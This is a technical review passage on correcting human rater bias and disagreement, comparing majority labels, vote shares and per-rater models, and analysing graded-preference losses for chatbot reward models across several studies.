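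### Correcting for a rater's habits

The most direct remedy is to compare a rater's grades with known answers. Suppose that a rater says "90%" about 50 answers that an expert has already checked, and 35 of them are correct. The researcher can then replace this rater's 90% with 70%. The estimate of 70% has a standard error of about six points, so correcting every level of the scale separately takes a lot of checked answers. Fitting a curve takes fewer:

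corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

One correction multiplies the log-odds of a rater's stated probability *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a number *b* and then adds a number *a*. Adding *a* corrects for severity or leniency, and multiplying by *b* corrects for overuse or underuse of the ends of the scale. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.39, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a stated 0.1 becomes 0.3.

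This method can also remove a bias that the raters share, if the experts don't have it too. It assumes that raters behave the same way on checked and unchecked items and don't change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions such assumptions, because a rater's severity may drift during an assessment, differ between the subjects being rated, or depend on what the rater has just seen. Spreading the checked items through the whole job would at least reveal drift. Matters of taste may have no known answers to check raters against.

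A researcher can standardise grades without knowing the correct ones by subtracting each rater's average from their grades and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If one rater averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, then a 4.5 from the first and a 4.0 from the second both become +1. The method assumes that the raters saw items of similar average quality and similar spread in quality. If the first rater received better items, standardising removes a real difference in quality.

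The many-facet Rasch model, which McManus and colleagues used for the physicians' exam, relaxes this assumption. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol use, the choice between neighbouring levels of a scale depends on four numbers:

log(probability of level *k* / probability of level *k* − 1) = item's score − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for level *k*

Suppose an answer's score is 0.5 above the combined difficulty and threshold for a mark of 4. When choosing between 3 and 4, a rater with a severity of 0 picks 4 about 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 picks it about 38% of the time. The model estimates severity and item scores together, so raters can grade different items as long as they share enough of them. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) proposes using item response theory, the broader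 family of such models, to correct human labels.

This basic version treats each rater's severity as constant and can't correct for raters who avoid or prefer the ends of the scale. It also measures severity only relative to other raters, so it can't detect severity that all the raters share.

Another option is to keep only the order of each rater's grades. All four raters in the first table put the five answers in the right order, so any habit that stretches, squeezes or shifts the scale has no effect on the result. The binning method of Xue and Hauskrecht goes further and ignores the order of items with nearly equal grades. Keeping only the order assumes that raters make distinctions, and one who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many ties. It also discards the level of the grades, so a rater who finds all five answers terrible may produce the same ranking as one who finds them all excellent.

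### Ratings against rankings

If only the order matters, a researcher can ask raters to compare items instead of using a scale, but comparisons don't always produce the same order as ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both types of judgement on 500 pairs of chatbot responses. Some workers rated each response from 1 to 7, and others chose the better one or called the pair equal. Combined across workers, the two sets of judgements disagreed on 59% of the pairs.

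Researchers sometimes cite this as evidence that people contradict themselves, as Zhao and colleagues do. In fact, 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons, so differences between people may account for part of the conflict. Most of the disagreement also involved ties:

| Result for a pair | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agree | 41% | 42% |
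| Only one of them is a tie | 45% | 49% |
| They favour opposite responses | 14% | 9% |

Even so, agreement was low. Unrelated human ratings and comparisons with the same proportions of ties and wins would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance. The GPT-3.5 results, from 42,000 pairs, are better evidence that the format matters, because the same model made both kinds of judgement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports widespread inconsistency between the scores and pairwise choices of every AI judge it tested.

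The disagreement may come from how responses are shown, as well as from the scale. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two responses shown together. These ratings disagreed with those of single responses on 58% of pairs, although both used the same scale. Seeing two responses side by side may draw attention to different qualities.

Conflict between ratings and comparisons can affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. They measured how often human judges preferred the chosen response to one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses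 separately, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, with a gain of 5.0 points against 4.3.

Zhao and colleagues had the same painting specialists rate all the paintings and then, after two days of rest, compare pairs of them. The specialists agreed with each other more when comparing. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

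On single pairs, all five specialists in a panel gave the same verdict 42.4% of the time when comparing paintings, against 28.7% when the researchers derived the verdicts from ratings. So the number of judgments, about 24 comparisons per painting from each specialist against one rating for each quality, doesn't fully explain the higher agreement. The specialists already knew the paintings when they compared them, which may have raised their agreement, and greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy.

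Comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours of the specialists' time against seven for the ratings. A ranking from one specialist's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking from comparisons. The corresponding correlation for ratings was 0.791 with one specialist and 0.910 with three. If time is limited, hiring more people to rate may be better than collecting comparisons.

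Zhao and colleagues combine ratings with comparisons, because comparisons alone don't show how high or low the scores should be overall. They pick a few paintings whose ratings the specialists closely agreed on, fix these near scores of 2, 3 and 4, and use the comparisons to place the other paintings around them. Two statistical methods then gave nearly identical scores, but their results differed considerably without the fixed paintings. Choosing the fixed paintings by agreement is risky, though, because if the whole panel rates them too severely, every other score will be too low as well.

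## Consistent disagreement between raters

The corrections in the last section assume that raters who disagree are trying to give the same answer. Some raters disagree because they hold different standards, and no correction can reconcile their labels without favoring one standard over another. Developers often handle disagreement by training on vote shares, which don't show why the raters disagreed.

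### Three ways to get a 60/40 vote

Suppose that 60% of a large pool of raters mark an answer "correct" and 40% mark it "incorrect". Carelessness could produce this split if four in five raters click at random and the rest know that the answer is correct. An ambiguous answer could also produce it if every rater has a 60% chance of saying "correct" each time they rate it. Or the raters may fall into two groups, each certain of its own answer.

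| Source of the split | Two raters agree | One rater answers the same way twice | Vote on an easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicking | 52% | 60% | 60/40 |
| Ambiguous item | 52% | 52% | nearly unanimous |
| Two camps | 52% | 100% | nearly unanimous |

Collecting more votes on the same item won't distinguish these three cases, because the vote share and the agreement between raters are the same in all of them. Asking each rater to label the item twice shows whether raters are split into consistent camps, and adding easy items shows whether they are careless.

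In real data, people may settle on one reading of an ambiguous item and stick to it. In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) show a small, blurry photograph from CIFAR-10H that 33 raters labelled "dog", 13 "deer" and four "horse", although the official label is "deer". Uma and colleagues interpret the split as a sign that the image is confusing, which is plausible, but the 33 votes for "dog" could also be a shared mistake.

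Consistent disagreement occurs even in tasks that seem to have right answers. In their later survey, Uma and colleagues describe research in which annotators labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. The annotators systematically disagreed about cases such as "stone" in "stone lion", which could be a noun or an adjective. Experts disagreed in the same way as non-experts, and more detailed instructions didn't settle the hard cases.

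### Two camps and a new rater pool

In an earlier example, some raters dated the start of the Second World War to 1939 and others to Japan's invasion of China in 1937. Suppose that 60% of the pool chooses 1939, and that raters make no random errors and never change their minds. The answer "1939" then gets the soft label [0.6, 0.4]. If the developer recruits a new pool in which only 30% hold that view, the same answer gets [0.3, 0.7], and its majority label changes from "correct" to "incorrect".

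The general formula adds up the camps:

vote share for "correct" = sum over camps of (camp's share of the pool) × (how often the camp says "correct")

Suppose one camp of raters accepts an answer 90% of the time and the other accepts it 20% of the time. If 60% of a pool's raters come from the first camp, the pool's expected acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In a second pool, where only 30% do, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Collecting more votes from the first pool only makes the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

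With small panels, consistent disagreement can look like random error. If five raters from the first pool judge each question and each camp always gives the same answer, "1939" is the majority answer on about 68% of panels. On a set of questions that divide the camps this way, the majority label would change from one question to the next depending on who was on the panel. This variation averages out over many questions, but the resulting average reflects the mix of camps in the pool.

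### What each type of label keeps

Suppose the same raters also judge the claim that the war lasted six years. The 1939 camp accepts both answers and the 1937 camp rejects both, so each answer gets a vote share of 0.6. A model that samples its two verdicts independently from those probabilities will accept one answer and reject the other 48% of the time, although no rater did so. The raters' individual labels would have shown that everyone who accepted one answer also accepted the other.

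| Information | Majority label | Vote share | Per-rater labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular class | kept | kept | kept |
| Size of the minority | lost | kept | kept |
| Who was in the minority | lost | lost | kept |
| Whether the same raters disagree elsewhere | lost | lost | kept |
| Result for a pool with a different mix | lost | lost | recoverable if the camps are known |

Collecting per-rater labels requires no extra annotation, because vote shares are calculated from individual votes. But if a dataset publishes only the totals, its users can't recover how each rater voted.

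### CIFAR-10H and the first comparisons

Joshua Peterson and colleagues made vote shares popular in image classification in 2019, when they released CIFAR-10H, a dataset of more than 500,000 votes on 10,000 photographs. They reported that networks trained on the vote shares did better on unseen data, even against networks trained on soft labels from distillation. Uma and colleagues point out that these experiments used a single dataset and left out other methods of learning from several raters' labels.

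Uma and colleagues added two datasets with fewer and less accurate votes. One contains words from Twitter posts, with five votes per word. The other is LabelMe, a set of photographs of places, with about two and a half votes per photograph. Individual raters were right 68% to 69% of the time on these two sets and 95% of the time on CIFAR-10H. The table gives accuracy against the official labels:

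| Training labels | Words | LabelMe | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 89.2% | 97.2% | 65.2% |
| Majority label | 77.9% | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 77.5% | 83.4% | 65.7% |
| Plain vote share | 79.0% | 83.5% | 66.6% |
| Softened vote share | 80.0% | 84.9% | 65.5% |

The softened version uses a formula called softmax, which gives some probability even to classes that got no votes. If a LabelMe photograph has two votes for one class and one for another, the plain shares are 67% and 33%. Softmax changes these to 46% and 17% and gives about 6% to each of the six remaining classes. This helped on the two smaller sets of votes, probably because 11% of the items had no votes for the official class. It made results worse on CIFAR-10H, where every item had at least one vote for the official class.

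Vote shares beat majority labels on all three datasets. On LabelMe, plain vote shares only tied with Dawid and Skene's method, and they did better only with extra softening. Official labels were far better on the two datasets with unreliable raters. The later survey covered more datasets and had similar results. Training directly on soft labels worked best when many good raters had judged each item, and otherwise a combination of official and soft labels usually gave the best accuracy.

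Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, compared merging several noisy labels into one with training on each separately. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training separately on seven "correct" votes and three "incorrect" ones has the same average loss as training on [0.7, 0.3], so their comparison also applies to majority labels and vote shares. Merging three independent votes by majority reduces a 20% error rate to 10.4%, but a 40% error rate only to 35.2%, and leaves one training label instead of three. They conclude that separate labels are better when error rates are high or raters are few.

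Their theorem compares upper limits on the loss, so it can't show which method does better in a given case. It also gives little support to the claim about few raters. By their formula, at 90% confidence, separate labels count as extra information only when each item has at least about 28 raters. With fewer raters, majority labels have the smaller upper limit whenever voting removes any errors. The theorem assumes that raters err independently around one true answer, so it doesn't cover groups of raters who consistently disagree with each other.

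### Small gains in accuracy, larger gains in matching the votes

More recent studies have compared majority labels with vote shares from the same raters.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets. In ChaosNLI, 100 raters decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, about seven raters judged the politeness of each text. The third was a selection of 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs on which raters disagreed to varying degrees.

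*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) also used ChaosNLI. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) used all of CIFAR-10H.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new labels for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for synthetic digits designed to be ambiguous. About six raters per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Their figures below come from the strongest of three networks, on images the raters disagreed on.

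KL divergence measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, and is 0 for a perfect match. In each pair of figures, the first is for majority labels and the second for vote shares:

| Source | Items | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Singh and colleagues | POPQUORN | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
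| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H selection | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Kohli | ChaosNLI | 76.9% → 77.8% | 0.226 → 0.136 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | CIFAR-10H | 85.7% → 86.9% | 0.575 → 0.356 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 73.7% → 76.6% | 1.661 → 0.669 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Synthetic digits | 60.7% → 65.1% | 0.905 → 0.479 |

The mismatch fell in every row, by 13% to 60%. (Singh and colleagues give their average reduction as 32%, but their figures average about 20%.) Accuracy often hardly changed, as one would expect, because a vote share and its majority label have the same top class.

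The two ChaosNLI results suggest that a weaker model gains more accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on fixed text representations, and it gained 3.5 points. Kohli fine-tuned a whole network that had already been trained on the task, and its gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance.

Whether graded labels improve calibration depends on whether it is measured against the majority label or the raters' vote shares. A common calibration score treats the majority label as the truth. If 62% of raters say that one sentence implies another, a model that gives this class 62% matches the raters exactly but is underconfident by this score. On this score, Kohli's majority-label model did better than the graded-label model (0.036 against 0.098, where lower is better). When Kohli scored calibration against the vote shares, the graded-label model did better (0.031 against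 0.090). The second score is the right one for a developer who wants the model to predict what raters would say.

New labels can also improve a model just by correcting old mistakes. To control for this, Pavlovic and colleagues compared training on the new vote shares with training on the new majority labels. On synthetic digits that all the raters agreed on, accuracy rose from 77.7% with the original labels to 92.5% with the new majority labels and 96.5% with the vote shares, so most of the gain came from better class labels. On the handwritten digits the raters disagreed on, the new majority labels made no difference, but the vote shares raised accuracy by about three points.

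### Softening or information about the item

A vote share softens a label and also indicates which items are doubtful. Researchers dispute how much of the benefit depends on identifying doubtful items, since label smoothing softens labels without extra annotation.

Collins and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10S, their set of stated probabilities from about six raters for each of 1,000 mostly disputed photographs. They changed the labels of 900 training photographs and left about 6,100 others with ordinary binary labels. As a control, they gave the 900 photographs uniform labels in place of human ones. Kohli and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used label smoothing for the same purpose. The table shows the mismatch with the votes, measured by KL divergence in Kohli's case and by cross-entropy in the others:

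| Source | Binary labels | Softened without votes | Vote shares | Part of the gain from softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 2.03 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 61% |
| Kohli | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.136 | 57% |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | 0.728 | 0.626 | 0.510 | 47% |

So roughly half the improvement was available without any votes. (For Kohli, the table uses the best of five smoothing strengths, which slightly favours smoothing.) In Collins and colleagues' experiment, uniform labels also gave almost all of the improvement in calibration against the most probable class. But these labels still gave the network some information about which images were hard, because only these 900 photographs received them, and Collins and colleagues had chosen most of the 900 because raters disagreed about them.

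Softening every label by the same amount can't teach a model which items are doubtful. Kohli tested this by measuring the correlation across items between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement. The correlation was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with the five smoothing strengths, and 0.64 with vote shares. Rescaling the smoothed model's confidence afterwards made almost no difference, and the gap was even larger with a second type of network. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found correlations of 0.29 for majority labels, 0.21 for smoothing and 0.39 for vote shares.

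Kohli also divided the test items into three equal groups by how much the raters disagreed. The figures are again KL divergences:

| Training labels | Little disagreement | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote share | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did best on the most disputed items, where the votes are already close to an even split, but its error on the clearest items was more than twice that of vote shares.

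Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's other control changed too much at once to help settle the dispute. They swapped the vote distributions between photographs at random, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. But the swap gave most photographs the wrong top class as well as the wrong level of uncertainty. Swapping distributions only between photographs with the same top class, such as two photographs of cats, would have been a better test.

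The synthetic digits provide some further evidence that the content of the label matters, because their original labels, generated by a model, were already soft. After training on these labels, a network's confidence had almost no correlation with the share of raters who were unsure about an image (−0.09). The correlation was −0.44 after training on human majority labels and −0.68 after training on human vote shares. Even binary human labels therefore made the network's confidence track human doubt more closely than the model's soft labels did. The comparison is confounded, though, because the human raters also changed the top class of about a third of the images.

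### Whether both formats had the same votes

On CIFAR-10H, Uma and colleagues' soft labels beat the official labels by 1.4 points, but each soft label combined about 51 raters' votes, which gives it an advantage over a binary label from one rater. Their comparison of soft labels with majority labels is fairer because both come from the same votes.

Vote shares keep much of their advantage even with far fewer votes. Kohli built soft labels from random subsets of the 100 votes and compared them with the majority label. The table shows how much of the improvement from the full vote shares remained:

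| Votes per item | Match to the vote shares | Knowing which items are doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes give a fair estimate of the largest class, which has the most influence on the match to the vote shares. Measuring how divided the raters are takes more votes, because it also depends on small minorities. The savings are somewhat overstated, since Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training.

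The same votes can also train a model as binary labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with two ways of training a network on one vote at a time. One draws a random vote for each photograph at the start of every pass through the data, and the other works through the photograph's votes in a fixed order. With random drawing, a photograph with 70% "cat" votes is labelled "cat" on about 70% of passes, so on average the network is trained towards the same target as with the soft label.

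With all the votes available, the two formats performed equally well. With five votes per photograph, cross-entropy was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 and 0.565 for the two binary methods. The binary methods also did better with 10, 25 and 50 votes, but with five runs per setting, no single difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Keeping each randomly drawn vote for 50 passes before replacing it made the result much worse (0.669, against 0.503 with a new draw every pass).

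Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found larger gains for binary votes where the small sample of votes was further from the full distribution, although the correlation was weak. This fits poorly with the argument that a less variable label trains a better model. Perhaps a network fits a wrong vote share more easily when it is trained on the same number in every pass. Collins and colleagues also got slightly better results by training a network on one rater's answer at a time, whether that answer was a vote or a set of probabilities.

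In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six text datasets. Training on all the separate votes and training on vote shares were often the two best methods, and both clearly beat majority labels on most datasets. Majority labels do worse because they discard the minority's votes. With a large language model, separate votes did better than vote shares on two datasets. Binary labels can therefore preserve disagreement if the developer keeps all of them.

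Asking raters for probabilities instead of single votes reduces the number of raters needed, but Collins and colleagues found no clear advantage in total time. Networks trained on probabilities from their six raters per photograph performed about as well as networks trained on CIFAR-10H's 51 votes per photograph. A rater took a median of 32 seconds to give a full set of probabilities and about 1.8 seconds to cast a vote, so six raters took 192 seconds per photograph and 51 voters took about 92. Asking only for the top class and its probability would take six raters an estimated 77 seconds, assuming each part of the original question took equally long. Networks trained on those answers also did about as well as networks trained on the votes. Stated probabilities are still attractive when raters are scarce, as with medical specialists.

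None of these experiments tests whether a developer should buy more votes per item or more items. Kohli used 217,900 votes on 2,179 training items, enough to label about 72,600 items with three votes each. The extra items might have improved accuracy far more than the other 97 votes per item did, especially if most of the extra items were clear. Kohli acknowledges that the experiment holds the set of items fixed and doesn't test this tradeoff.

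### When disagreement follows groups

The experiments so far treat raters as interchangeable. Testing whether disagreement follows groups requires a record of who gave each vote. In the example where two camps accept an answer 90% and 20% of the time, two raters from the first camp agree 82% of the time, two from the second agree 68% of the time, and one from each agree only 26% of the time. If disagreement were unrelated to camp, all three figures would be about 53%.

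POPQUORN, a dataset created by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens, has evidence of such differences. Singh and colleagues cite Pei and Jurgens's finding that raters' demographics meaningfully influence their judgements of politeness. With fewer than seven votes per text, the mix of raters can easily differ from one text to the next, so part of what looks like a difference between texts may be a difference between their raters. Singh and colleagues trained on the pooled votes, so their results can't separate the two.

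Professional background can also matter. Kurniawan and colleagues used a dataset of 11,000 requests for legal help, in which an average of 5.5 practising lawyers chose the relevant areas of law for each request. Agreement was modest, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They attribute the disagreement to the lawyers' different specialisations and years of experience, and regard all the readings as valid. They know the data and their explanation is plausible, but they don't report comparing agreement within and between specialisations.

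Kohli also tested chatbot conversations, using a version of the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) with 990 conversations, each judged for safety by about 70 raters. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in matching the vote shares but only 62% of the improvement in identifying which conversations divided the raters, much as on ChaosNLI. Kohli used only the vote totals for each conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether different groups of raters voted differently.

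ChaosNLI doesn't identify its raters, so it can't be used to answer the question either. The missing identities also limit Kohli's most careful check, which trained models on the votes of 80 raters per item and tested them on the votes of the remaining 20. Training on vote shares still worked best, with a correlation of 0.58 between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement, against 0.42 for smoothing. But all 100 raters came from the same pool, so any camps would have made up about the same share of both groups. Testing the two-camps problem would require training on one population's votes and evaluating on another's.

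### Models that predict each rater

A model can keep the raters apart by learning to predict each one's labels. In the design that Kurniawan and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. A shared network turns each item into a numerical summary of its features.
2. A separate output for each rater turns this summary into a probability for every class.
3. During training, a rater's label adjusts that rater's output and the shared network. Outputs for raters who didn't judge the item stay as they are.
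4. To get a single prediction, the developer combines the outputs.

The shared network matters because most raters label too little of the data to train a full model for each of them.

The last step can bring back the problems of ordinary labels if it rounds each output. Suppose three outputs put the chance that an answer is correct at 60%, 30% and 90%. Their average is 60%, which is much like a vote share. Rounding each output first gives two votes out of three, or 67%. In Kurniawan and colleagues' legal data, one network with rounded outputs predicted no votes for several areas of law. They suspect this happened because some classes are rare, which makes it hard for any one output to pass 50%.

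Keeping the outputs separate solves the two-camps problem more directly. A model that has learned both camps' answers about the war can predict a vote share of 0.6 for the first pool and 0.3 for the second without new labels. It can also answer consistently from one camp's point of view. The developer must know which raters belong to which camp, or infer it from their answers, and must still decide whose standard the final system should follow.

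Kurniawan and colleagues named training on separate votes and training on vote shares as the strongest methods overall, ahead of two methods that train directly on a soft evaluation score. They did not rank combined per-rater models among the strongest, but they scored every method on how well it predicted the pooled votes, which gives no credit for predicting which raters would disagree. They also asked experts to choose between predicted vote distributions, and even the scoring method that best matched the experts' choices correlated only modestly with them.

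Some methods instead use raters' identities to find one right answer. One of them, deep learning from crowds, estimates each rater's biases and corrects for them. In Uma and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than soft labels on CIFAR-10H (68.3% against 66.6%), but its probabilities matched the votes much less closely (a cross-entropy of 3.51 against 1.11). It was less accurate than soft labels on the other two datasets.

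Another method in Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison scores raters by how well they agree with the majority and gives less weight to items judged by low-scoring raters. This makes sense if the raters in the minority are careless. But if they consistently apply a different standard and are always outvoted, they score zero despite their consistency.

Per-rater models can treat a rater's systematic error as a difference of opinion. An output trained on a severe rater's labels reproduces that severity, whether or not the rater holds a different standard. On questions of taste or values, a severe rater and one with high standards may give exactly the same labels.

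## Graded human preferences in reward models

Chatbot developers often ask raters for judgements of taste, such as which of two responses is better and by how much. The strength of a preference is a graded label, and developers have tried several ways of using it to train reward models. Few experiments have tested how labelling errors affect these methods, and most of those used random errors.

### The binary loss and four ways to add strength

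The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If *s* is the preferred response's score minus the other's, then

probability that a rater prefers it = σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

A reward difference *s* of 0 gives a predicted preference probability σ(*s*) of 50%, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the loss −log σ(*s*), which pushes *s* upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(*s*). This push weakens as *s* grows but never reaches zero, so with a binary label a larger difference always gives a lower loss.

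Afsharrad and colleagues describe three existing ways of using strength, each with numbers that developers choose by hand, and propose a fourth that learns its numbers from the data:

- A margin *m* changes the loss to −log σ(*s* − *m*). The developers of Meta's Llama 2 tried margins from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better".
- A weight multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference.
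- A soft target *p* changes the loss to −*p* log σ(*s*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*s*). One set of values gives "slightly better" a target of 0.75.
- Ordinal regression divides the range of score differences into intervals, one for each level of preference. The probability of a level is σ(upper threshold − *s*) − σ(lower threshold − *s*), and the loss is minus its logarithm. The model learns the thresholds along with the scores.

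Suppose a rater marks response A "slightly better" than response B, and the reward model currently scores A 0.5 higher. For ordinal regression, suppose also that "slightly better" covers score differences from 0.3 to 1.2 and "significantly better" covers differences above 2.5. These thresholds are invented.

| Method | Loss | Push for "slightly better" | Difference at which this push stops | Push for "significantly better" |
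|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.47 | 0.38 | never | 0.38 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.97 | 0.62 | never | 0.92 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.47 | 0.38 | never | 1.13 |
| Soft target of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.52 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Only the last two methods treat "slightly better" as "not much better". If the model already scored A two points higher, these two methods would reduce the difference, while the others would increase it.

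Mistakes also affect the methods differently. Suppose the model has correctly learned a difference of 2 in favour of A, and a rater accidentally marks B "slightly better". The push in the wrong direction is 0.88 with the binary loss, 0.95 with a margin, 0.88 with a weight, 0.63 with a soft target and 0.87 with ordinal regression. Ordinal regression gives almost no protection against this error. Weights help only if raters' mistakes tend to be weak preferences, because a mistaken "significantly better" counts three times as much as a mistaken "slightly better".

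Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed another variant in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, which multiplies the difference by 2*p* − 1 before applying the binary loss. This gives a push of 0.22 in the example. A tie (*p* = 0.5) then has no effect, whereas a soft target of 0.5 pulls the two scores together. Ignoring ties makes sense if raters use them when they can't decide, and pulling the scores together makes sense if a tie means equal quality. Their soft labels came from AI feedback, so their experiments don't show how human strength ratings behave.

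### Results with the original labels

Ordinal regression needs a limit on the size of its thresholds. If a model places every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, so both can grow indefinitely. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large thresholds. Their most successful version also makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "slightly better" covers the same range of score differences whichever response comes first.

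They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people compared responses on a scale from −3 to 3. RewardBench and RM-Bench then tested how often each reward model gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
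|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft target | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Symmetric ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Ordinal regression had the best average on both benchmarks, but it came first in only seven of the 12 individual comparisons. With one model on HelpSteer2, it tied for last on RewardBench, and the soft target came first. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

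None of the models in this comparison used the plain binary loss. Afsharrad and colleagues compared binary and ordinal training in a separate experiment, using Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2. The binary model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282, or 35% fewer. This is the most direct evidence in their work that strength ratings add useful information, though it rests on one run of each method.

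The average size of the errors also fell, from 3.83 points to 0.50. This comparison is less informative because the two models may use different score scales. The binary loss always favours larger score differences, while the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Multiplying every score by eight would make a model's errors eight times as large without changing its rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical difference between its scores.

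The ordinal model also predicted preference strength more accurately than the other graded models. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the other models after training, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%.

### A "systematic" shift that averages out

To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways. One shifted labels by a single level, and the other replaced them with levels drawn at random. The symmetric ordinal model then scored as follows on RewardBench:

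| Labels changed | Shifted one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The label shift is a form of random error, because each changed label moved up or down with equal probability, independently of the others. Such errors average out to nearly zero, except at the ends of the scale, where, for example, a 3 can only stay at 3 or fall to 2. The paper nevertheless calls the shift systematic and concludes that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

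The shift also never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", and a tie becomes a slight preference in a random direction. Binary labels made from the shifted data would therefore contain no reversals, and a binary model might have done just as well. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a binary model on the corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show that using grades helped.

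Learned thresholds should be able to correct for some systematic errors. If every rater overstated the strength of every preference by one level, 1 would become 2 and 2 would become 3. The levels would stay in the right order, and the model could move its thresholds to match, although it could no longer separate the top two levels.

Thresholds can't correct for a bias towards a particular kind of response. Suppose all raters favour the longer response by one level. If the shorter response is slightly better, they label the pair a tie, and if the two are equally good, they label the longer one slightly better. The direction of the error depends on which response is longer, but the thresholds are the same for every pair. The model can fit these labels only by giving longer responses higher scores.

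Random replacement was a harder test. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench score by 8.6 points. The replacement reversed only about 21% of the preferences, because a random draw from the seven levels reverses a preference three times in seven.

With 25% of labels replaced, the reward model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%) but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance matches the baseline. Chance may explain some of this drop. In the shift experiment, the score rose by 3.8 points when the share of changed labels increased from 75% to 100%, so single runs may vary by about that much.

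### What the theory covers

Liu, Pan and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for graded labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). They assume that the average grade across raters equals the Bradley-Terry probability that one response beats the other. They then prove that graded labels give a tighter limit than binary labels on the gap between a model's performance in training and on new data. The argument resembles the variance argument for distillation. Its assumption about the average grade fails when all raters share a bias.

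Random flips pull probabilities towards one half, which shrinks a reward model's score differences. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, a true difference of 2 shrinks to about 1, and no difference can exceed 1.39. The better response still scores higher, but a chatbot trained on the scores gets a weaker signal about how much better it is.

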